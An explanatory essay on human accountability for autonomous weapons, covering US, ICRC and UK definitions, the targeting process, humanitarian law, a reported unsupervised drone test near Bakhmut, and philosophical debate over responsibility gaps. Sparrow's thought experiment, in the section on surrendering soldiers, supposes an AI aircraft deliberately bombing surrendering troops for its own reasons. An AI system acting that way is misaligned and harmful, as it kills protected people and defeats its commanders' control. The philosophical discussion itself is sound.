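# Human Accountability for Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Weapons, and the Training of the Ethicists Who Work on Them

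## Weapon autonomy and how a target comes to be attacked

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Navies have relied for decades on simple ones, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could aim, and land mines also fit the definition. Cheap drones and image-recognition software have since expanded the range of targets such weapons can find and the areas they can search. Whoever activates the weapon does not choose the particular vehicle or person it strikes. Philosophers, lawyers and diplomats have argued for about twenty years over who should answer for a strike that goes wrong, and armed forces now employ or consult ethicists to advise them on the question.

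Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Two officials who both oppose such weapons may therefore have different machines in mind.

### What the US definitions turn on

A common starting point is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The White House ordered another update in June 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the think tank CSIS.

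The 2023 glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a system of this kind whose operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon malfunctions. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revision had dropped the word "human" before "operator". The change doesn't affect the meaning, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

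The Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether an operator has selected the target, so weapons with identical electronics can be classified differently. An operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks and sends a weapon against it has selected the target, even if the weapon works out which tank to hit first. An operator who sends the same weapon to destroy any tank of a certain model has not selected the target, because a type of target does not count as a "specific target group".

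People often describe these distinctions in terms of a control loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The US Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, matches the directive's categories to a person's place in this loop. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the person is "in the loop", and the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen. With an operator-supervised weapon, the person is "on the loop", and the attack goes ahead unless he or she stops it. With a fully autonomous weapon, the person is "out of the loop". The metaphor is useful but imprecise because it covers only the moment of attack. Someone who is out of the loop when the weapon fires may still have chosen the area, the time and the kind of target.

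Autonomy is a property of a machine's particular functions, not of the machine as a whole. An armed aircraft may take off, navigate and land by itself but release a bomb only on a pilot's order. A mine cannot move, but it selects and attacks targets by itself. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and home in on the target, as long as the operator decides what to engage. Some weapons have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so switching modes can change their class.

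### A broad definition and a strict one

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses a definition close to the Pentagon's but applies it more widely. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, its sensors trigger the strike by matching something in the surroundings to a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The technology can be crude and need not involve AI, so mines count, although the Pentagon expressly left them out of its directive. The definition also covers close-in defence guns, the active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, and some loitering munitions, which are armed drones that circle over an area until they find something to hit.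 It does not cover weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that somebody has already defined.

The UK Ministry of Defence has defined autonomy much more narrowly. Its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and to choose its own course of action from that understanding. A machine that follows preset rules in response to its sensors was only "automated", however little a person had to do with it. No weapon then in service came close to meeting the definition of autonomous. It makes some sense to keep a separate word for a machine that could interpret a commander's purpose. But if regulation used this definition, a government could promise never to field autonomous weapons and still keep every weapon on the ICRC's list.

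The table applies the US and ICRC definitions to five systems. None would have counted as autonomous under the 2017 British doctrine.

| System | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | The person's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen ship | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | In the loop |
| Ship's close-in defence gun, automatic mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | On the loop |
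| Drone that steers itself in the last seconds | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | In the loop |
| Loitering munition sent to search an area | Autonomous | Autonomous | Out of the loop, or on it if an operator can call off the attack |
| Software that lists targets | Not a weapon system | Decision support, not a weapon | In the loop, as long as a person decides |

Some homing missiles start looking for a target only in flight, and then attack what they find within the seeker's field of view. The operator has chosen a particular ship, but the missile may attack a different one if other ships are in view. The Pentagon still classes such missiles as semi-autonomous, but only if crews follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that the chosen target is the only one in view.

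Jamming often cuts a drone's radio link as it nears its target, so the operator marks a vehicle on the screen and software holds the aim for the final stretch. In this form of terminal guidance, a person selects the target, but if the software may switch to another vehicle of the same type, the software is making the selection.

Nobody picks the specific object that the loitering munition attacks. Israel's Harpy, for example, flies over an area and dives on a radar whose emissions match those in its library. A munition of this kind becomes semi-autonomous if it has a camera and a data link and an operator must approve each target. In automatic mode, the gun engages whatever meets its criteria while a sailor watches, but a crew can also set it to wait for permission.

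Target-listing software cannot fire a weapon. The ICRC holds that a system that feeds information to a weapon does not make the weapon autonomous if a human decides. CSIS would go further and treat the software-run "kill chain", the sequence from detection to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. The rules would then cover the stage where much of the target selection may happen, but they would also classify a great deal of ordinary military computing as weaponry. Separate rules for decision-support systems might achieve the same result with less confusion.

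### From objective to damage assessment

A strike comes at the end of a long administrative process, and most of the people who shape it are nowhere near the weapon. Suppose an air force wants a munition that finds and attacks enemy radars. Designers build the controls and write the target profile, the pattern of emissions that will count as a match. Testers then try the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures, as the directive requires. Procurement officials decide whether to buy it, and some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials. Legal advisers carry out a weapons review, which checks whether the state can lawfully use the weapon at all. The military services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do.

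All this happens before anybody has named a target. US joint doctrine divides what follows into six phases:

1. The commander sets the objective and the limits, for instance to open a corridor through the enemy's air defences without striking near a certain hospital.
2. Intelligence analysts find candidate targets, vet them and rank them. A legal adviser checks that each one is something the force may attack.
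3. Planners match weapons to targets and estimate the damage, including the damage to civilians.
4. The commander approves the plan and assigns units to it.
5. The unit plans its mission and carries it out. Operators find the target, fix its position, track it, confirm the decision to strike and engage.
6. Analysts assess the damage and advise on whether to strike again.

For a guided bomb, a person takes part in every step of the fifth phase. For the radar-hunting munition, finding, fixing, tracking and engaging all happen after the operator has launched it. People exercise their judgment earlier, when a designer creates the target profile, a planner draws the search area on a map and a commander sets the time limit. These choices replace a gunner's identification of the target by sight. The directive therefore requires that a weapon complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent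 with the intentions of the commander and operator, and otherwise break off or seek further input. The ICRC objects even to saying that such weapons make "decisions", because, it argues, a human always makes the decision to launch and so to attack.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, puts three duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks.

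Under the rule of *distinction*, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. They also may not attack fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, when civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A munition that searches for tanks for six hours could find one on an empty road or one beside an occupied apartment block. Both are military objectives, but the rule may forbid using a large warhead against the second.

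*Precautions* are practical steps to verify the target, choose the means and timing that best spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. For example, a sailor supervising a ship's gun takes a precaution by stopping the gun on seeing an airliner enter its field of fire.

Each duty calls for a judgment about particular circumstances, and the user of an autonomous weapon has to make it without knowing what the weapon will strike, or exactly where and when. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, though it concedes that states and lawyers disagree about when an attack starts. On this reading, the user must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for changes the user could reasonably foresee. Nobody could honestly give that assurance without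 tight limits on targets, place and time.

Militaries already mostly keep to such limits. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, which are military by nature and remain so between launch and impact. Usually no civilians are nearby or barriers keep them out, and an operator who can intervene is almost always watching. Mines are the main exception. Because of their record, states restricted them and later negotiated a ban on anti-personnel mines.

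### The test near Bakhmut

A test in eastern Ukraine departed from nearly all of that practice, if the account of it is true. In June 2026, *New Scientist* published a report by Matthew Sparkes that autonomous drones had killed soldiers two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew toward the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they came across, and two Russian soldiers died. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* identifies the source as Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to *New Scientist* at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. His company called the setting "Terminator Mode". AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that there was no video feed or other link to the drones, and that the company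 has not repeated the trial.

The evidence establishes only that Kokhanovskyy said this. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, just west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024, and adds that Kyiv had not confirmed it. Ukraine officially fields no weapons that select and engage targets without a human, and its rules prohibit the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. The later coverage relies on Kokhanovskyy too, so it does not corroborate his account. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) presents the deaths as fact and counts "at least two", with more certainty than one manufacturer's word justifies. Drones without a link send back no pictures of what they hit, so any count of the dead must rest on some other observation.

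The test may not have been the first of its kind. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used the Turkish Kargu-2, a loitering munition, against retreating fighters, and described the weapon as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating without that link.

As Kokhanovskyy described them, the ten drones were autonomous weapons under both the US and ICRC definitions, and nobody was supervising them. They probably did not meet the 2017 British definition, because an order to destroy everything in an area leaves no intent to interpret. That order also makes the test legally troubling. "Everything it sees will be killed", Kokhanovskyy said of the drone. Such an order is compatible with distinction only if whoever launched the drones had good grounds to believe that no civilian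 was in the area, and that no soldier there was wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC doubts that anyone could know this in realistic combat. A man laying down his rifle to raise his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. The evidence is better for a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, because forensic analysis showed that it had been flying without a link to any operator.

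## Being responsible, accountable and liable

If one of the ten drones near Bakhmut had killed a farmer, people would have asked who was responsible, and they could have meant several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart invented a story to distinguish these meanings, and Karin Boxer discusses it in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. A sea captain is responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he gets drunk every night and is responsible for the loss of the ship, although he insists that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors consider him sane, and so responsible for his actions. The courts find him legally responsible for the deaths, and he is morally responsible for them too.

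Hart distinguished four main senses of "responsibility", and *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent, 2010) distinguishes six. Five notions matter most in arguments about autonomous weapons: causing a harm, holding a role with duties, being morally responsible, being accountable to someone and being legally liable. People often confuse them, but each can be present without the others, with one possible exception.

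### Five notions

*Causing a harm* is the broadest of them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) borrows a test from legal theory: a cause is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together are sufficient for the outcome. By this test every event has many causes, which can include storms and machines. If a woman asks a farmer to plough a certain field on Tuesday and a bomb kills him there, she is a cause of his death. She had no duty to prevent it, deserves no blame, owes nobody an explanation and has broken no law.

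A person who *holds a role* has duties before anything goes wrong. The role may be brief and informal. In Hart's example, two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. An officer guarding prisoners when his government collapses still has a duty to feed them, even if no superior or court remains to check on him. If he feeds them, there is no harm for which anyone could blame or sue him.

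*Moral responsibility* for an outcome means deserving praise or blame for it. A holidaymaker who watches a stranger's child drown in shallow water deserves blame, even if he holds no post, has nobody to report to and is in a country whose law imposes no duty to rescue strangers. Porter and colleagues hold that nobody is morally responsible for a harm without being a cause of it, so on their view his failure to act must count as a cause of the death.

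Reed's *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* defines *accountability* as "the obligation to explain one's action to a forum" (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems). The forum might be a court, a parliament or a commanding officer, and it can judge the explanation and impose consequences. A new minister may have to explain to parliament a disaster that happened under her predecessor, even though she did not cause it, had no duties at the time, is not to blame and faces no lawsuit. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" differently, to mean deserving resentment or punishment for falling below a moral standard.

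*Legal liability* is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. If a delivery driver carelessly causes a crash at work, the employer may have to pay for it, even if it chose and trained the driver well and was not otherwise at fault. Lawyers call this vicarious liability.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Under the *control condition*, the person must have acted freely enough. Porter and colleagues ask whether the person could practically have chosen otherwise. A soldier forced at gunpoint to launch a weapon could not have.

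Under the *knowledge condition*, the person must have been aware of the relevant facts, such as what they were doing and its likely consequences. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses what he thinks is a light switch, but it starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John controlled his finger but did not know he was starting a treadmill, so he seems blameless unless his ignorance was his own fault.

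Philosophers disagree about how precisely a person must foresee a harm to be blamed for it. Some would blame John for the broken arm only if he had foreseen that kind of injury, while others think it is enough that he foresaw somebody getting hurt. The difference matters a great deal for a weapon that searches for its own targets, because its user can rarely foresee which object it will strike in error but may well foresee that it will sometimes make errors. The looser requirement seems right, since a man who fires into a crowd can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know whom he would hit.

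People can be negligent without noticing a danger, if they should have known about it. In common-law countries, they are liable for negligence if they owe somebody a duty of care and fall short of what a reasonable person in the same job would do, and if this causes a harm that the duty was meant to prevent. Someone who notices the danger and goes ahead anyway is reckless. In a 2018 essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, a serving military lawyer complained that people who discuss military AI concentrate on deliberate and knowing wrongs and pay too little attention to negligence and recklessness.

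It is harder to say whether moral blame extends as far as the law of negligence. Suppose John never read the manual. He may be to blame for that, but if he did not realise that he needed to read it, we must look for an earlier fault, and so on back. The philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that he is blameworthy only if this chain ends with somebody knowingly doing wrong. Few chains end that way, so on their view most blame for ignorant wrongdoing is a mistake.

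Their opponents reply that it is enough if the person should and could have known. George Sher gives the example of a mother who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children. A row at the school keeps her for several hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. She never decided to neglect it, yet most people would blame her.

Armed forces can often avoid this dispute because they specify in writing what their personnel must find out. An operator who skips a briefing generally knows he is skipping it. The dispute matters more when everyone carried out the required checks but missed a danger in plain view.

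### The tractor case

An operator sends a loitering munition to search a marked area for armoured vehicles. The munition classifies a farm tractor as one, dives on it and kills the driver. Nobody intended this. The munition is a cause of the death, but it has no duties and cannot be to blame because, according to Porter and colleagues, an AI system cannot choose to act differently. No legal system treats an AI system as a person either.

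The *designer* who built the classifier is also a cause of the death. Her duties are to meet the specification and document the weaknesses she knows of, and she is accountable to her employer, which is accountable to the defence ministry. Whether she is to blame depends mostly on what she knew. Porter and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a crewless ship loses its radio link and its software fails to recognise another vessel in time, partly because salt has covered the cameras. Several sailors die in the collision. Nobody can list in advance every situation in which such software will fail, but salt on a ship's cameras is foreseeable. Similarly, it is hard to excuse a designer who knew that her training images included hardly any tractors and told no one. If she put the problem in the manual, she has probably met her responsibilities. A civil claim would more likely be against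 the manufacturer than against her.

The *tester* had a duty to try the weapon under realistic conditions. If he tried it only on tanks and army trucks, his omission may be a cause of the death, since a trial with farm machinery might have exposed the error. But his superiors may have given him only a desert range and three weeks. Porter and colleagues hold that a duty must be achievable and must not conflict with the person's other duties, and a tester with a fixed deadline may not have had a fair chance to do the job properly. He could still have reported what he had left out. If he did, the people who approved the weapon have to explain why they went ahead. If he signed without mentioning it, he has to explain himself to them and shares the blame.

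The *commander* approved the search area and the time limit. US Army regulations make accountability easy to establish here: "Commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do." Brian Michelson, who spent thirty years in the army, quotes this rule in The Strategy Bridge and argues that autonomous weapons pose no special difficulty. He asks readers to imagine an AI-enabled attack helicopter killing dozens of civilians by mistake, then points out that a crewed American gunship did the same in 2015, when it struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The army already formally investigates such events, and an investigation can end in criminal charges, dismissal, changes to equipment or exoneration.

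Michelson makes a good case about accountability, but a commander may have to answer for a death without deserving blame for it, because someone who is held accountable can still be exonerated. The commander in the tractor case deserves blame if he knew that people were farming the area, or would have known if he had read the reports on his desk.

The *operator* was the last person to act, and his duty was to use the munition as he had been trained to. If it has no data link, he could do nothing after launch, so the only question is what he knew or should have known at launch. Porter and colleagues similarly argue that the crewless ship's remote operator is not to blame for failing to steer after the link failed, though he may be to blame for failing to raise the alarm. If the munition does have a link and the tractor was on the operator's screen for three seconds, the question is whether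 anyone could have recognised it in that time. The operator, like the commander, has to answer to military investigators. Whether either is criminally liable depends largely on his state of mind and, for the commander, on the law of command responsibility.

### Many hands and the nearest human

Each person's share of responsibility may be small. The problem of many hands arises when it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but not any one member, according to a definition by Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors quoted in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). The British courts faced such a case after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 and nearly two hundred people drowned. *Responsibility incorporated* (2007) recounts that the official inquiry found the company sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts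 could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault.

The tractor case could go the same way. Suppose the designer knows that the classifier does badly on tall vehicles in low sun, and the tester knows that nobody tried it on farm machinery. The commander knows that the area is farmland, and the operator knows that it is ploughing season. Anyone with all four facts would have foreseen the strike, but each person has only one, and none is alarming by itself. In a single chain of command, somebody should usually have had the job of putting the facts together, and the blame goes to the person who neglected that job or to the leaders who never assigned it. But the designer works for a contractor, outside the chain of command, and perhaps no officer had the authority to ask her what she knew.

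Blame can also fall too heavily on one person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Yet neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped, so lowering the nose,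 the correct response, set it off again. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

The pattern differs from ordinary scapegoating because it can follow from the rules. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a handover within that time goes wrong, the machine has by definition not failed, so only the pilot is left to blame. Military testing could have the same effect. If the army accepts a munition with a known error rate, the munition can hit a tractor and still perform to specification, and attention will turn to whoever launched it.

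A person in this position may still be at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent but object that she alone carried the criminal liability.

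Elish relies on a few famous accidents, so it is unclear how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public only after nearly two years, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most exposed to blame straight after a highly publicised accident. A video of the burning tractor, posted the same afternoon, would put the operator in that position.

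### Assigning duties and finding fault

Blame concerns what has already happened, while people assign duties to shape what happens next. Clear duties make accidents less likely and give investigators a standard for judging what people did. But even if an army lists every duty in advance, a strike may still go wrong without anybody being to blame.

But suppose everybody in the tractor case does everything on such a list. The designer documents the weaknesses, and the tester finds that the classifier mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for an armoured one. The commander chooses an area from which all civilians have reportedly left, and the operator checks again before launch. The driver comes back for his tractor at dusk, and the munition kills him. Nobody has neglected a duty, and *The Food Warden*, a paper on responsibility in synthetic biology, points out that a person who has done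 nothing wrong is not blameworthy. One could still blame whoever accepted the error rate, but that decision may have been reasonable too. Philosophers who believe in a responsibility gap argue that autonomous weapons will cause many deaths for which blame seems due but nobody is blameworthy.

Even someone who neglected a duty is not always to blame for the death. If a tester skipped a trial that the classifier would have passed, the omission made no difference.

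Governments can create accountability and liability by making rules. They can require a named officer to explain every strike, or require that victims' families be compensated whoever was at fault. But rules cannot make a person blameworthy, because blame depends on what that person controlled and knew. Reed favours what she calls imputed accountability, under which people or institutions would have to answer for acts they may not have committed themselves. She thinks it necessary because states review their weapons unevenly and have failed to agree on common rules, but concedes that a credible international mechanism for it will not be easy to achieve.

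## The argument that no one can be responsible

The farmer who came back for his tractor at dusk died even though everybody had done their job, and such bad luck can happen with any weapon. Some philosophers make a stronger claim about autonomous weapons. They argue that once a machine is independent enough, nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does, so armies must not use it. Andreas Matthias, who worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel in Germany, made the argument about machines in 2004. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, added the part about war three years later.

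### Machines that learn on the job

Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine between its maker and its user. The maker specifies what the machine does in normal operation, and a user who runs it within that specification takes on both control and responsibility. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is, because exploding is not part of a candle's normal operation.

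Matthias argues that this division fails when a machine changes its own rules during use. For example, a Mars rover might film each stretch of ground, record how hard it was to cross, and steer by these records. It might then drive into a hole even though its operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. Its programmer could truthfully say that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on experience gathered on Mars. Neither would have had enough control to deserve blame, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

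Better engineering cannot remove the errors entirely. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some, and its designer must allow for them. Matthias gives the example of lifts in an office tower that adapt to the traffic. One of them leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait. In a footnote, Matthias argues that such averages do not help settle responsibility, because they do not guarantee that a machine won't err.

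The argument is weakest in that footnote. People can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing whom it will harm, as the man who fires into a crowd is. Matthias partly concedes this when he says that the lift maker might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. He has shown that nobody may be responsible for the particular error, but it doesn't follow that nobody is responsible for taking the risk.

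His main examples also involve machines that keep learning after delivery. A manufacturer can instead freeze a munition's classifier after training, so that it does not change in use. This makes the weapon somewhat more predictable, but the makers still cannot read what a neural network has learned and have to infer it from tests.

### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks readers to imagine an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers. The soldiers have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knows what it is doing and has its reasons. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or perhaps it wants revenge for other robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should charge here.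 His argument runs as follows:

1. A war can be just only if it is possible to hold someone responsible, fairly, for the deaths in it.
2. It would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible for what such a machine does.
3. It would be unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
5. Sending such machines to war is therefore wrong.

Unlike a radar-hunting munition, the aircraft in this story forms its own aims, revises them and acts on them. Sparrow compared the autonomous weapons of his day to other long-range weapons that may go astray, so anyone using his argument against today's loitering munitions has to add to it. He agreed that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected armies to drop the requirement as combat sped up and enemies jammed radio links. He also saw a version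 of the problem in decision support, when a fighter pilot fires because software has marked an aircraft as hostile.

### Whether a just war needs someone to blame

Sparrow's main reason for the first claim is respect. If nobody takes responsibility for killing enemy soldiers, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". Relatives also have a right to know who killed a soldier and why, and courts must be able to identify the culprits to prosecute war crimes. He accepts that in any war some accidents are nobody's fault. A weapon becomes unacceptable only if its nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold individuals responsible for the casualties it causes. He thinks anti-personnel mines already fail this test.

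The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but sees little reason to worry about them. He argues that they do not give people less reason to take care, because a gap arises only where nobody was careless or malicious. Negligent engineers and reckless operators are as blameworthy as ever.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), replies that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. This settles little, because Königs could drop the word "gap", speak of deaths for which nobody is to blame, and ask again what is so bad about them. Champagne's better point is that engineers cannot be expected to foresee what a truly autonomous machine will do. He rejects a comparison with a soldier who shoots an arrow with all reasonable care and kills the wrong person. He suggests a closer comparison with the revolver in the film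 *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which is loaded with little cartoon cowboys, one of which he imagines heading off in a direction of its own choosing. He asks whether we would issue such guns to the police. Presumably we wouldn't, and an official who did would be reckless, so even in this example there is somebody to blame.

Königs's answer concerns incentives, so it does not address the point about respect. But Sparrow accepts artillery, so he cannot demand a kind of respect that artillery fails to show. When a shell lands off target, no one has chosen the person it kills, but someone decided to fire knowing that shells go astray, and for Sparrow that is enough. The consistent version of his first claim therefore requires someone to be responsible for the decision to use a weapon and for the risks of using it, but does not require a human to choose each victim.

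### The designer, the commander and the dog

Sparrow agrees that careless programmers are to blame. He excuses careful ones on two grounds. If they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyer has taken on that risk. And a machine that learns may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

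The comparison with parents is poor because a weapons company can choose among tested prototypes and hold a weapon back until it passes a safety trial, and parents can do neither with a child. The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that there are no responsibility gaps, because either a harm was blameless and nobody is escaping blame, or someone is indirectly to blame, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator who let a dangerous machine into use. They think the real problem is a *control gap*, which exists when a machine does not control its own behaviour well enough for the risk to be morally acceptable. Sparrow's aircraft aims well but would fail this standard because it does not respond as it should to a surrender. The advantage of this view is that engineers can work on a control gap before anyone dies.

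It is harder to argue that the commander is not responsible. Sparrow grants that an officer who launches a merely unpredictable weapon is responsible in the same way as one who orders artillery fire. But people expect smart weapons to be more accurate than artillery, and if a weapon really chooses its own targets, an unintended strike can result from its choice rather than from inaccuracy. Its orders influence its actions but don't determine them. Sparrow concludes that at some point it is no longer fair to hold the commander responsible for the weapon's choices.

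Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects an assumption behind the argument for a gap, that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. An officer who can keep the aircraft on the ground can make sure that it bombs nobody. The mechanic could have kept it on the ground too, but blame requires knowledge as well as control. The commander is to blame for sending the flight if he knew, or should have known, that it carried a serious risk of an atrocity, but probably not if a thousand earlier flights had given no sign of that risk.

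Trained dogs are a useful comparison because, like autonomous weapons, they decide whom to attack, and nobody considers them morally responsible. Deane Baker makes this comparison in his book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*. It also appears in *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, an entry in an ethics tool for British defence project teams made with the defence ministry's research laboratory. If a combat dog causes undue harm, its owner or handler is accountable, and the trainer or even the breeder may face questions. The authorities may put the dog down to protect the public, but not to punish it. Somebody who looks after a neighbour's dog is also accountable for it, even without knowing much about it. The neighbour shares the accountability if he forgot to mention that the dog dislikes postmen.

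This comparison weakens Sparrow's argument more than it may seem to. He says that autonomous robots would fall uneasily between tools, which only cause things, and people, who are responsible for what they do. He puts child soldiers there too, because they make real decisions that their commanders don't fully control but don't understand enough to deserve punishment. Dogs seem to belong there as well, and armies use dogs without anyone concluding that their wars are unjust because nobody can be blamed for what the dogs do. Child soldiers are also a doubtful example for Sparrow, because most people would blame whoever sent children into battle for much of what the children did there.

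Still, the dog comparison supports accountability more easily than blame. A handler who trained the dog well and held the leash properly has to explain a bite, and perhaps pay for it, despite having done nothing wrong. A drone is also harder to restrain than a dog. The quadcopters near Bakhmut, if the account is true, had no link to anyone who could have called them off.

### Blaming the machine

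Sparrow thinks that a machine cannot be responsible unless we can punish it, and that punishment has to involve suffering. A court could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or scrap it. None of this would satisfy a victim's family unless the robot suffered in a way that could move people to pity. But a robot capable of that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still put a person's life at risk.

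Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept this part of Sparrow's case. Courts do fine companies, which feel nothing, but they argue that a fine works only because it costs human beings money. One could also object that blame doesn't need punishment, because people blame dead generals. Even so, a machine would have to be able to understand that it had done wrong before it could be blamed.

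Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, a post for the US Naval Academy's ethics centre, argues from logic alone that there is no responsibility gap. Either an autonomous weapon is a genuine agent or it isn't. If it is, it bears responsibility for its own decisions and has rights, or at least interests that matter morally. If it isn't, the people who designed and used it are responsible. Robillard believes that no program will ever be conscious. He also worries that talk of gaps encourages engineers to think they aren't responsible.

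That worry is reasonable, but the argument doesn't work. A dog is an agent of a kind but isn't responsible for what it does, so agency doesn't always bring responsibility. And if the weapon is only a tool, a person is not necessarily to blame when it kills, because tools can fail even when everyone took care. Robillard himself accepts that there are genuine accidents for which nobody is responsible, and adds that they are not unique to autonomous weapons. This conclusion is more modest and more believable than his denial that there are gaps.

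### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens propose that if nobody is responsible by ordinary standards, somebody could volunteer to be. They suggest that a president or general should write a "blank check", accepting the blame or praise for whatever the robots do as a condition of holding the office. A ship's captain already accepts something similar on taking command. Nobody has to sign, but the robots should not be deployed unless someone does. An official who risks prison will presumably examine the test results carefully.

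Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard make a similar proposal, which Chomanski (2023) discusses in *A Moral Bind?*. They would permit an autonomous weapon only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for any of its actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. They call this a "moral gambit" because the person is betting that no such action will occur, and they want institutional safeguards for it.

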